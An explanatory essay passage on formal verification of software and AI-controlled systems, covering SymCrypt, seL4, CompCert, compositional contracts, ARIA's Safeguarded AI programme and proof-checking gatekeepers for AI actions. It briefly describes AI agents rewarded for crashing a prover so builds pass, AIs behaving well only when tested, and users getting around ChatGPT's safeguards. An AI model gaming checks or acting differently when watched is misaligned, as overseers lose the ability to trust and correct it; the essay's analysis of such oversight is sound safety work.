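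None of the proved properties restricts how long an operation takes, so code could satisfy them all and still have a timing leak like the one in the password checker. Ho and colleagues say that their proofs do not cover such leaks. SymCrypt's Rust code is written to avoid them, but the proofs cover only its results, and Microsoft tests the compiled binaries for leaks. A theorem about an Arm model applies to a real phone only as far as the phone's chip behaves like the model.

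DeepMind's approach requires a complicated model, but it removes the compiler from the trusted base. Ho and colleagues have to trust the Rust compiler, Aeneas and a companion tool that extracts the code.

### Proofs made by hand

Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, not twenty years as Tom's Hardware writes. Klein and colleagues (2009) report that 11 of those person-years went into proofs specific to seL4, and most of the rest into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. They expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years, including writing the kernel itself.

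They proved that seL4's C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. While working on the proof, they found 144 defects in code that had already been tested. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the result from about 9,500 lines of C to the compiled Arm binary. Verified machine code therefore predates the work of Chaudhuri and colleagues, who claim only the first proofs that connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

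CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the source program. Xavier Leroy (2009) reported that it took 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and 3 person-years of work. About 14% of the lines were the compiler's algorithms and 76% were proof.

Proofs can be much shorter when the code suits the tools. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) report 300 to 400 lines of handwritten proof for 500 lines of Arm code from ML-KEM, presumably not counting the large libraries the proof uses.

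| | Code | Proof | Proof lines per line of code | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 | 20 person-years |
| CompCert (2009) | 5,900 lines of Coq | 32,000 lines | 5.4 | 3 person-years |
| ML-KEM transform (Amazon) | 500 lines of Arm code | 300–400 lines | 0.6–0.8 | not given |
| SymCrypt (2026) | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines, including specifications | 14 | about a week of agent time and a few days of review for each new algorithm |
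| Signal harness (2026) | a compiled binary | 6.5 million lines | not comparable | four weeks, team size not stated |

Assuming a working year of 220 eight-hour days, seL4 took about four hours of work per line of C, and CompCert a little under an hour per line of compiler code. The ratios in the table don't rank the projects by difficulty, partly because AI agents have little reason to keep a proof short and a single line of C can become several instructions.

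These projects were also good candidates for verification because they had natural specifications. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that such systems, which include compilers and small kernels, are a tiny and unrepresentative niche. Cryptography also belongs in it, since Ho and colleagues could copy the published ML-KEM standard into Lean almost line by line. A messaging app has no comparable standard for how to sort its conversations, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide one.

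### A helicopter with an attacker on board

The American defence research agency DARPA tested verified software under attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report that professional attackers had six weeks and the full source code, and found no way to break into a rebuilt quadcopter.

Researchers then applied the methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4 to isolate the flight-critical software from other programs, such as the camera's, but didn't verify all the code. The attackers started with full control of the camera's part of the computer. They could crash that part, but they couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight.

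Six weeks of failed attacks can't prove that no attack exists. But attackers aren't bound by a theorem's assumptions, so they can test whether those assumptions hold in the real system, which the proof checker can't do.

### Where the bugs were

Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Some of the bugs made servers crash or return wrong answers to clients.

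| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| unverified code that connects the system to disks and networks | 11 | Verdi could lose data if a server crashed while saving its state |
| specification | 3 | the gap for repeated requests in IronFleet's specification, mentioned earlier |
| verification tools | 2 | a build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| verified protocol code | 0 | |

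Tests of CompCert gave similar results. Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled them with different compilers and compared the outcomes. They reported more than 325 bugs, including some in CompCert's front end, which wasn't verified at the time. In about six processor-years of testing, they found none in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, but they found optimisation bugs in every other compiler they tested.

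CompCert's proof was valid, but its model of the PowerPC processor contained an error. A certain PowerPC instruction has room for a 16-bit number, from −32,768 to 32,767, and the model didn't include that limit. For programs with very large stack frames, the compiler therefore produced instructions that don't exist. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected them.

So the bugs were outside the proofs. Better proof-writing AIs won't change this by themselves, because the proofs were already sound, but they can make it practical to verify more of the surrounding code. A proof about a binary covers any connecting code in the binary, but it needs models of the operating system and the processor, and those models add to the lines that people must get right. If one error per thousand lines survived review (a made-up rate), 26,000 trusted lines would contain 26 errors.

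Ordinary tests are good at finding such errors. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit aimed at the edges of verified systems, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Testers can also run the same instructions on a processor model and a real chip, and any difference in the results means one of them has a mistake. Ho and colleagues test their Lean specifications by running them against official examples of inputs and outputs. CyberScoop reports that Apple combined proofs and conventional tests for its cryptographic code because its tools couldn't verify every part of it.

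The build tool that reported a crash as success would be more dangerous with AI agents, which may run a verifier thousands of times with nobody reading the logs. Training that rewards a passing build would also reward an agent for crashing the prover.

### When the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. If a programmer changes the body of a function but it still meets its old specification, only the proof about that function needs updating, because proofs about its callers rely only on the specification. If the specification changes, the callers' proofs may fail too.

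The effort needed to verify changes to the seL4 kernel varied widely. A new system call that combined a few existing ones took the team a day to write and less than a week to verify. A feature that affected the whole kernel took several months to design, write and test, and then 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

Proofs about machine code are more fragile. A new compiler version can produce different instructions from the same source, so the theorem about the old binary doesn't apply to the new one. For Signal, the 1.2 million lines about the protocol should still be valid, but any of the other 5.3 million might need repair.

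Automatic checks quickly show what a code change has broken. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about the core of Signal's new post-quantum code. They rerun whenever an engineer changes that code and report any broken invariant. This is practical if the proofs run fast enough. In Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024), the proofs for individual algorithms take two and a half to twelve minutes.

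AI can now do much of the work of repairing proofs. Ho and colleagues first needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. An agent now takes about a week, with a few days of human review, to specify, write and verify an additional algorithm. They don't credit AI with the whole difference, because their tools also improved. But they say agents remove much of the tedium of updating proofs when code changes often.

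Lean's slides also describe how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified part of the compiler for Move, a language for financial programs on blockchains. The 39,000 lines took 27 working days, and Sergey estimated that they would have taken five to six months without AI. Nobody did the work without AI for comparison, so the exact saving is uncertain. Claude handled proof repair and routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

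Agents can also port a proof from one proof assistant to another. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel agents ported CompCert from Coq to Lean in six weeks. The agents had a complete proof to follow, so this result doesn't show how long a new verified compiler would take.

An existing proof is also useful when someone wants faster code. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) finds that agents can rewrite programs to run faster and prove the changes correct, for example by removing intermediate data or reordering a computation. It recommends choosing functions by their share of an application's running time, since doubling the speed of a function that takes 2% of that time saves only 1% of the total.

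A new version of the proof assistant can break a proof even if the program stays the same. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes agents that rewrite valid Lean proofs to make them shorter or faster to check. Each replacement has to pass on every required version of Lean. This tidying may become more important as AI-written proofs accumulate. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that formally verified code can still be sloppy. A badly organised proof can be valid and still be much harder to repair than a well-organised one.

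Some changes require more than repairing a proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives an example in which the author tries to prove that a function is associative and finds that it isn't, because of the data type he chose. He has to choose another type and rework the whole formalization.

The specification can stay fixed when changes to a program are routine. But Signal has changed its protocol several times since 2023, and each new protocol needs new specifications. An agent can draft the new specification and prove that the program meets it, but if the new specification omits a protection that the old one had, a person has to decide whether the omission was intended.

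## Assembling verified parts into one guarantee

The proof about Signal's harness assumes contracts for low-level cryptographic code, and Microsoft's proofs cover similar code in SymCrypt. Even if both were about the same library, combining them would require someone to show that Microsoft's proofs establish the contracts that the Signal proof assumes.

Functions that are each proved correct can still give a wrong result when combined. SymCrypt's `reduce` function finds the remainder on division by 3,329, and its proof covers inputs below 6,658. Suppose another function multiplies two such remainders and is proved to return the exact product. Given 3,327 and 1,665, it would return 5,539,455, and `reduce` would then calculate −1 instead of 3,328. Both proofs are valid, but the multiplication proof doesn't establish that the product is below 6,658.

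A system can also fail even when every part gets the inputs it needs, because nobody proved the property that matters. For example, two traffic lights at a crossing might each have a proof that it turns green once a minute. Drivers need the two lights never to be green at the same time, but each proof covers only its own light.

### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract specifies how a component will behave if stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. Dafny's `requires` and `ensures` lines form such a contract for a single function call. Components that run side by side and keep influencing each other are harder to handle. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) traces the method for such systems to Amir Pnueli's 1985 work.

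A system of two water tanks shows how this works. Every hour, *a* litres of rain fall into each tank, and each tank releases half of the water it held at the start of the hour. The upper tank releases *m* litres into the lower one, which releases *o* litres into a drain.

```
      rain a
        |
        +-------------------+
        |                   |
        v                   v
   +---------+    m    +---------+    o
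   |  upper  | ------> |  lower  | ------>
   |  tank   |         |  tank   |
   +---------+         +---------+
```

If the upper tank holds s litres and the lower one t, then an hour later they hold s/2 + a and t/2 + m + a. Their contracts are:

| | Assumes | Safe level | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tank | a ≤ 10 | s ≤ 20 | m ≤ 10 |
| Lower tank | a ≤ 10 and m ≤ 10 | t ≤ 40 | o ≤ 20 |
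| Both together | a ≤ 10 | s ≤ 20 and t ≤ 40 | o ≤ 20 |

Capucci and Myers require two proofs for each component: that a safe state and an acceptable input always lead to another safe state, and that the output meets the guarantee in every safe state. For the upper tank, the new level is at most 20/2 + 10 = 20, and the tank releases at most 20/2 = 10. For the lower tank, the new level is at most 40/2 + 10 + 10 = 40, and the tank releases at most 20. The safe level works like a loop invariant, so the tanks must also start at safe levels.

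To join the components, write α for an assumption and γ for a guarantee, with subscripts 1 and 2 for the upper and lower tanks and none for the whole system. The rule for this diagram requires three more proofs:

- α(a) ⇒ α₁(a), so the upper tank gets acceptable rain.
- α(a) and γ₁(m) ⇒ α₂(m, a), so the lower tank gets acceptable rain and an acceptable flow from above.
- γ₁(m) and γ₂(o) ⇒ γ(o), so the two guarantees give the one for the whole system.

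All three are obvious here. None of them refers to how a tank works, which makes the method useful for large systems. If somebody installs an upper tank that can release 12 litres an hour, the proof for that tank may be correct, but the proof of the lower tank's assumption will fail.

Somebody still has to come up with the contracts. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, call this much harder than using contracts that already exist. A complete description of the neighbouring component always works as an assumption, but it saves no effort. According to *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012), the main challenge is therefore finding a small assumption that is still sufficient. "At most 10 litres" is a small one. An AI can search for such assumptions the way it searches for loop invariants,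 since a bad choice makes some proof fail.

### When two promises depend on each other

Water flows only downwards in the diagram, but many systems have loops, and the obvious way of combining guarantees is wrong for them. Suppose one component guarantees x = 0 if y = 0, and another guarantees y = 0 if x = 0. Together, these contracts don't ensure that x and y are both 0. The values x = y = 1 also satisfy both contracts, because neither assumption holds and so neither guarantee applies.

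The argument works if each promise concerns the next moment and both values start at 0. Lean accepts this version:

```
theorem both_zero (x y : ℕ → ℕ) (hx : x 0 = 0) (hy : y 0 = 0)
    (A : ∀ t, y t = 0 → x (t + 1) = 0)
    (B : ∀ t, x t = 0 → y (t + 1) = 0) :
    ∀ t, x t = 0 ∧ y t = 0 := by
  intro t
  induction t with
  | zero => exact ⟨hx, hy⟩
  | succ n ih => exact ⟨A n ih.2, B n ih.1⟩
```

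Both values are 0 at time 0. If they are 0 at time n, each component's guarantee ensures that its own value is 0 at time n + 1. Neither value can be the first to become nonzero, because the other would have had to be nonzero earlier. Without the hypotheses `hx` and `hy`, both values could be 1 forever.

Capucci and Myers build the delay into their definition of a component. A component's output depends only on its current state, and an input affects only the next state. A guarantee about the present output therefore never depends on the present input, and loops are safe as long as every component starts in a safe state.

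Guarantees that something will eventually happen are harder to combine. Two programs might each be guaranteed to reply eventually to any message they receive. If each waits for the other to send the first message, both guarantees hold but nothing ever happens. Induction doesn't help, because neither program goes wrong at any particular moment. Capucci and Myers' framework covers only claims that a system stays in safe states, and they leave this wider class of properties to future work.

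### Replacing a part

A refinement proof shows that a detailed system does only what a more abstract description allows. The seL4 proofs, for example, relate C code to an abstract description of the kernel. Refinement also lets somebody replace one component without repeating the proofs about its neighbours.

Suppose a new upper tank releases a quarter of its water each hour instead of half. It holds at most 40 litres, because 40 × 3/4 + 10 = 40, and releases at most 40/4 = 10. The new tank has to be twice as large, but its contract with the rest of the system is the same, so everything proved about the lower tank remains true. In general, a replacement is safe for the rest of the system if it assumes no more than the old part did and guarantees at least as much.

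Capucci and Myers also have a rule for moving between levels of detail. Suppose an engineer models the upper tank's temperature as well as its level. A function that drops the temperature turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. If the levels change in the same way in both models, the bound of 20 litres also holds in the detailed model, and the engineer doesn't have to prove it again. The rule concerns safe states, so a property such as secrecy may not carry over.

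### Three chances in 10,000

Some guarantees can only be probabilities, because components wear out and sensors fail. Suppose a mission uses three components, and each fails with probability at most 1 in 10,000 as long as its assumptions hold. Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be these failures. Then

P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃) ≤ 3/10,000.

The sum of the three failure probabilities is an upper bound on the chance that at least one failure happens, even if the failures aren't independent. That chance is at most about 2.9997 in 10,000 if they are independent, and at most 1 in 10,000 if one cause always makes all three happen together.

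One component's failure may make another's assumption false, so that the other's guarantee no longer applies. These later failures don't increase the bound. The mission can fail only if some component fails first, while its own assumptions still hold, and the sum already includes the probability of that first failure.

An assumption about the outside world adds its own chance of being wrong to the bound. If all three components assume that no more than 10 litres of rain fall in an hour, and there is a 1 in 100 chance of a heavier storm during the mission, the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 103 in 10,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the weather, and no proof about the components can reduce that part. Quoting "3 in 10,000" without stating the assumption would be badly misleading.

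### ARIA's change of course

These calculations are easy because the tanks fit one simple model. A power grid is harder to model because it involves controllers that switch in discrete steps, voltages that change continuously and weather that is partly random. The main attempt to build a general method for such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027.

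*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan. Frontier AI would control safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and its success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. An early version of ARIA's programme page compares the intended guarantees to those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. The plan also included modelling tools, applications, and £18 million for a non-profit that would develop specialised machine learning.

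ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had each been more capable than he expected. A colleague asked why they didn't just stop after he mentioned that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the abilities he had meant to pay for.

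The decision looks sound a year later. Claude, which was not built specifically for ARIA's workflow, has since formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and written a verified proof checker.

In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. It moves the £18 million to the tools and gives a second reason for doing so, that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites DARPA's work on the helicopter that attackers couldn't disturb as evidence that verified components can withstand attack. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, had led that work. Ammann expects AI to remove the effort of writing proofs, which kept such work small.

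### A common language

The new thesis centres on what Ammann calls a "meta-ontology", a common language in which people can express, combine and refine the modelling languages of different fields. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of SQL databases.

The language has to cover systems with finitely or infinitely many states, and both random and deterministic behaviour. It also has to distinguish uncertainty with known probabilities from uncertainty with only known limits. If meteorologists know how likely each amount of rain is, one can calculate the probability that a tank overflows. If they know only that the rain never exceeds 10 litres an hour, the result should be a worst case, because invented probabilities would make it look more precise than it is.

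A common language also needs operators that join models, and specifications that survive the joining. ARIA's approach to this comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics about things that combine by composition, as when one function feeds its result to the next. The diagram of the two tanks shows the idea. It contains two functions:

- One works from the inside out. It takes the outputs of both tanks, (m, o), and passes on o.
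- The other works from the outside in. It takes m and the rain a, and gives a to the upper tank and both m and a to the lower one.

A tank has the same structure. One function turns its state into an output, and the other turns its state and an input into the next state. Mathematicians call such a pair of functions a lens. Since the tanks and the diagram are both lenses, installing the tanks in the diagram means composing lenses. The result is another lens, which can go into a larger diagram.

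Capucci and Myers observe that contracts fit into the same structure. They attach a condition to each set (an assumption to the inputs, a guarantee to the outputs, a safe region to the states) and require the functions to respect these conditions. Composing two lenses that respect their conditions gives a third that does too, which proves the joining rule once for all such diagrams, with any number of components. If "next state" is redefined suitably, the same argument covers components with several possible next states or a random one.

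### Energy as a contract

Voltages and aircraft positions change continuously, so engineers describe them with differential equations. To prove that such a system settles down, they often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. It is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. The function serves as a certificate because anyone can check it without solving the equations.

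Take a machine whose distance x from its resting position changes according to

dx/dt = −x + a,

where a is an outside disturbance. Let V = x². Since 2ax ≤ x² + a²,

dV/dt = 2x(−x + a) = −2x² + 2ax ≤ −V + a².

Under this contract, if the disturbance stays between −1 and 1, V falls whenever V exceeds 1, so a machine that starts within 1 of its resting position stays within 1 of it. Without any disturbance, the machine returns to rest.

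Now let the first machine disturb a second, whose distance y from rest follows dy/dt = −y + x/2. With W = y², the same method gives dW/dt ≤ −W + V/4. Adding the two inequalities gives

d(V + W)/dt ≤ −¾V − W + a² ≤ −¾(V + W) + a²,

so V + W is a Lyapunov function for the pair. A quarter of the first machine's decay has gone into making up for the trouble it causes the second. Capucci and Myers call this amount the slack. Their method proves the joined system stable if the slack uses up less than all of the decay. (Their own example of joining two systems in sequence compares the slack with the first system's assumption where it should be the second's, apparently a misprint.)

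The condition matters because stable machines can become unstable when connected. Suppose dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = −y + 2x. Either machine settles if the other is held at rest. But if both start at distance 1, x and y stay equal, so dx/dt = x and dy/dt = y, and both distances grow exponentially. The slack here is four times the decay, so the method rightly gives no guarantee.

It can also fail to give a guarantee for a stable system. If the second machine receives x instead of x/2, the slack equals all of V and the simple sum no longer works. The weighted sum 2V + W does, but whoever joins the machines has to find those weights.

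### A store that rejects unproved changes

Hundreds of AI agents need more than a formal language to work on the same system. Ammann proposes a database that accepts a change only if it comes with the required proofs, and then rechecks only what the change affects. Each agent would work on its own copy and merge its changes later.

Ordinary version control can merge changes that are safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose the lower tank can hold 42 litres, so up to 21 litres may enter it each hour. One agent proves that the upper tank may release 11 litres an hour instead of 10, since 11 + 10 = 21. Another proves that a new pipe may add 1 litre an hour, since 10 + 10 + 1 = 21. Together, the changes let in 22 litres an hour, so a full tank would have to hold 42/2 + 22 = 43 litres an hour later, one more than it can. If the agents edited different lines, a program that merges text would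 combine their changes. The proposed database would reject the merge and report which limit was violated.

Assembling the parts also requires keeping track of assumptions. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and a similar list for the tanks would include "no more than 10 litres of rain an hour". No proof supports this assumption, so Ammann wants monitors that compare the mathematical model with what actually happens. If 12 litres fell in an hour, a monitor could report which guarantees no longer apply.

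### Many agents and a few people

The people who supervise the agents don't need to read the contracts inside the system. If an agent chooses a bad limit for the flow between the tanks, either the upper tank's proof or the proof of the lower tank's assumption fails. The supervisors do need to read the assumption about the rain, the guarantee about the drain, and the descriptions of the tanks. A chain of 1,000 identical tanks would have 999 internal flows, but still only one outer contract and one description of a tank to read.

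Agents can make that outer contract grow, though, by adding assumptions. An agent that can't prove its tank safe might assume that no more than 5 litres of rain will fall. If 200 agents each add one reasonable-looking assumption, the supervisor has to judge all 200, and the studies of specification reading suggest that people tend to approve too much. So an agent shouldn't be able to add an outer assumption without a person's approval, and the person needs to see which guarantees depend on it.

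To address this problem, Ammann wants tools that would help people state their goals formally, show them edge cases and hidden assumptions, record where each choice came from, and direct their attention to the decisions that need it. In *Safeguarded AI*, Vilkinsons (2026), chief executive of the start-up HASH, says that HASH is in charge of this part of the programme. The thesis gives no measurements of how much a small team can supervise this way. Ammann also concedes that the agents' usefulness still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, even if nobody has to trust their proofs.

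Other organisations must also be able to rely on the result. A regulator who receives a valid proof needs to know that it is about the product on sale and not an earlier version. With proof-carrying code, the receiver checks this by recomputing the formula from the code. That doesn't work for a physical object such as a water tank, so somebody has to inspect it. Companies may also want to keep their designs secret, and Ammann suggests building on zero-knowledge proofs for this.

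### Results so far

The theory projects should eventually produce a single definition of the common language, about as long as a dissertation. The tooling page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 of these projects, of which 15 are active and 7 have closed. One result is a paper by Capucci and Myers, which received funding from two of the projects. It contains definitions and proofs but no software, and the authors hope practical implementations will follow.

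The applications have so far produced models and plans. According to the main programme page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, HASH's supply-chain project interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. Under ARIA's continuing call for proposals, teams work in eight-week sprints while a separate team attacks what they build.

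ARIA says it is still building and testing the toolkit. The published results support the view that contracts can have a common mathematical form, but they don't yet show that engineers can use it to verify a system they couldn't verify before.

### Is one language for everything a good idea?

A language general enough for every field may not suit any of them. Capucci and Myers ran into a version of this problem when their general construction didn't cover Lyapunov functions, partly because it doesn't allow for slack. They had to build that case separately. They say the result has the same flavour, but that similarity isn't enough for an engineer who wants one set of tools.

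Specialised methods also gain a lot from covering fewer kinds of system. The method of Ghasemi and colleagues can choose contracts for a whole network, even one in which every part affects every other, but only for linear systems whose parts influence each other weakly. A language for all systems can't assume these properties, but it could let a specialised method handle the parts that have them.

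There is still a good argument for a common language. Connecting every pair of ten modelling languages takes 45 translations, whereas translating each into a common language takes ten. Engineers could keep their familiar notation and never see the common one. Ten translations are also easier to verify than 45, which matters because any translation that nobody has proved correct becomes part of the trusted base.

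A more practical worry is that combining contracts can produce loose bounds. Suppose two gauges measure the same rainfall, between 0 and 10 millimetres, and each is off by at most 1 millimetre. Their readings can differ by at most 2 millimetres. But if each gauge's contract guarantees only a reading between −1 and 11, the contracts allow a difference of 12, because they omit that both gauges measured the same rain. A contract that guarantees a reading within 1 millimetre of the true rainfall brings the bound back to 2, but in a large system somebody has to know which facts the contracts should keep.

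Capucci and Myers' rule for slack can lose information too. Suppose five machines form a chain, and each passes half its movement to the next. If all five are checked at once, they use up a quarter of their combined decay, as the pair did. But if the machines are added one at a time using the general rule, the slacks add up. After four joins, the slack is 4 × ¼ = 1, the entire decay, so stability is no longer guaranteed, although the machines are as stable as before.

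Probabilities also add up. If the three components from earlier each fail with probability at most 1 in 10,000 per hour rather than per mission, the bound for a year of 8,760 hours is 2.6, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the whole year's risk to 3 in 10,000 by this method, each component would need an hourly failure probability of about 1 in 88 million.

Existing tools may also be enough for most purposes. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes several application projects, one of which uses PRISM, an established tool for checking systems with random behaviour. For cybersecurity, Lean, Dafny and similar tools already let people join verified functions through contracts, and the Signal proof didn't need a new language either. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post about its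 cybersecurity funding, ARIA invites teams to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on", which is sensible advice but won't test whether the common language is necessary.

Systems that mix switching controllers, continuous physics and chance, such as a power grid, would test it. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for such applications, though the existing projects will run to completion. Ammann still intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. She leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

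## Requiring proofs before an AI system may act

The case for a gatekeeper like the one in ARIA's original plan starts from the idea behind proof-carrying code, that a checker doesn't need to know anything about a proof's author. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies this idea to AIs that may be hostile and far more intelligent than people. Even such an AI can't prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. People could therefore demand a safety proof for every action it recommends and check the proof on cheap hardware.

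The argument assumes that the checker is sound, but Lean's kernel was not sound in July 2026. It also assumes that somebody can formally define a safe action, and several objections to the proposal concern this second assumption.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build proof checks into machines. Computer chips would run code only if it came with a proof that it follows the chip's rules, and drones and laboratory equipment would check a proof before each action. They apply this to a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and release it from drones. The design AI would need a proof that the design is safe for people, the DNA machine would need one before running, and the drones would need one before flying. An attack would have to get past every check, but the checks could share a mistake, such as a definition of "safe for people" that overlooks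 the new virus.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of such proposals. Each has a world model, a formal model of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a guarantee that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that harm never happens or an upper limit on its probability.

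Without a world model, a proof can only be about an AI system's outputs. It can show that a dose never exceeds 50 milligrams, but not that the dose is harmless, because that depends on the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in an AI system. ChatGPT was tested for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI may also recognise a test and behave well only during it. To show what tests can establish, they describe a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. The conclusion may also stop being true if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

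They prefer the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Each component can be weak or strong. These are some of the options that Dalrymple and colleagues rank:

| | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | models of cause and effect that experts have audited | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
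| Safety specification | a rule in English that an AI interprets | handwritten formal rules for limited properties | everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | improvised tests | tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | a proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough to read |

They think a strong guarantee needs at least a verifier that can determine how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't covered. Their proposed applications vary just as widely, from translating a program from C into Rust, which requires ordinary program verification, to stabilising the climate, which would require a model of how the whole climate responds to each intervention.

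### One decision at the gate

Suppose an AI controls the outlet of a reservoir. The safety specification limits the water's depth to 40 metres at all times. According to the world model, rivers and rain raise the level by at most 2 metres a day, and a fully open outlet lowers it by 3 metres a day. The water is now 34 metres deep, and a dry season is coming.

1. **Plan.** The AI proposes keeping the outlet closed for two days to save water.
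2. **Certificate.** It supplies a proof that the level stays within 40 metres on both days.
3. **Check.** The gate checks that the proof is valid and that it is about this plan, the approved world model and the approved specification.
4. **Action or fallback.** If the check succeeds, the outlet stays closed. Otherwise a simple backup controller opens it.
5. **Monitoring.** Instruments measure the inflow each day. If it exceeds 2 metres, the world model was wrong, and the backup takes over even though the proof was valid.

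The certificate could be this Lean proof:

```
theorem plan_safe (level day1 day2 : ℝ)
    (h : level ≤ 34) (h₁ : day1 ≤ 2) (h₂ : day2 ≤ 2) :
    level + day1 ≤ 40 ∧ level + day1 + day2 ≤ 40 :=
  ⟨by linarith, by linarith⟩
```

The water can't get deeper than 38 metres under this plan. Keeping the outlet closed for four days would fail the check, since the water could then reach 42 metres.

The backup needs as much thought as the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so a backup has to bring the car to a safe state. The backup should also rely on weaker assumptions than the plan does. Here, opening the outlet stops the water from rising as long as no more than 3 metres a day flow in, so the backup still works if the AI's assumed limit of 2 metres a day was slightly too low.

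A better specification would also require every plan to leave a margin so that the backup can act in time. A three-day plan would pass the check, because 34 + 6 = 40. But if 2.5 metres arrived on the third day, the water could reach 40.5 metres before the daily measurement triggered the backup.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI's actions for a limited time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a safety proof for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

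(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, this is 99.0% for 10 steps and 90.5% for 100 steps. Ten approvals of 10 steps each carry the same total risk as one approval of 100 steps, so shorter approvals help only if people or monitors use the new measurements to correct the model.

### When the probability of harm is uncertain

The reservoir's limit is absolute, but many specifications must allow some risk. Suppose an action is acceptable if its probability of harm is at most 0.2%, and the evidence shows only that this probability is between 0.1% and 0.4%.

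One planner treats its uncertainty about the world as Bayesian, which means that it assigns probabilities to the possible models. It considers two models, in which the risk is 0.1% and 0.4%, and gives the second a 27% chance of being right. Its average estimate is

0.73 × 0.1% + 0.27 × 0.4% ≈ 0.18%,

so it accepts the action.

Another planner has only the range and no sound basis for choosing those weights. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. If the planner must satisfy the specification in the worst case, it has to use 0.4%, which is twice the limit, so it rejects the action.

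The average can be misleading when the AI repeats the action. In 10,000 repetitions, the limit allows 20 cases of harm and the average predicts 18. But if one of the two models is right, the expected number is either 10 or 40. A Bayesian planner can also calculate the probability that the risk exceeds the limit. Here it is 27%, which may be reason enough to reject the action. The planner still needs a justification for the 27%, because a weight above one third on the higher-risk model would push the average over the limit.

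Searching for plans makes the problem worse, because an AI that examines thousands of plans and picks one with an estimated risk below 0.2% will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated.

However, if the true risk is 0.1%, the cautious planner has rejected an action with half the permitted risk. Trials in a safe setting could narrow the range. By the 3/n rule from earlier, 1,500 trials without harm would lower the upper limit to 0.2% with 95% confidence. But an action with a true risk of 0.1% has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 trials without harm, so the planner would usually need more trials to justify it.

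Refusing to act can also cause harm. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of dying without an operation and a 2% chance with it. A rule that limits the risk of death after any action to 0.2% would forbid the operation. Ammann therefore includes specifications that compare the probability of harm if the AI acts with the probability if it does nothing. Such a rule could allow the operation.

### Proofs about an output and proofs about a network

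The gate can check a plan without examining the AI that made it, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. Proving something about the network itself is much harder because the proof has to cover every answer the network could give to any allowed input.

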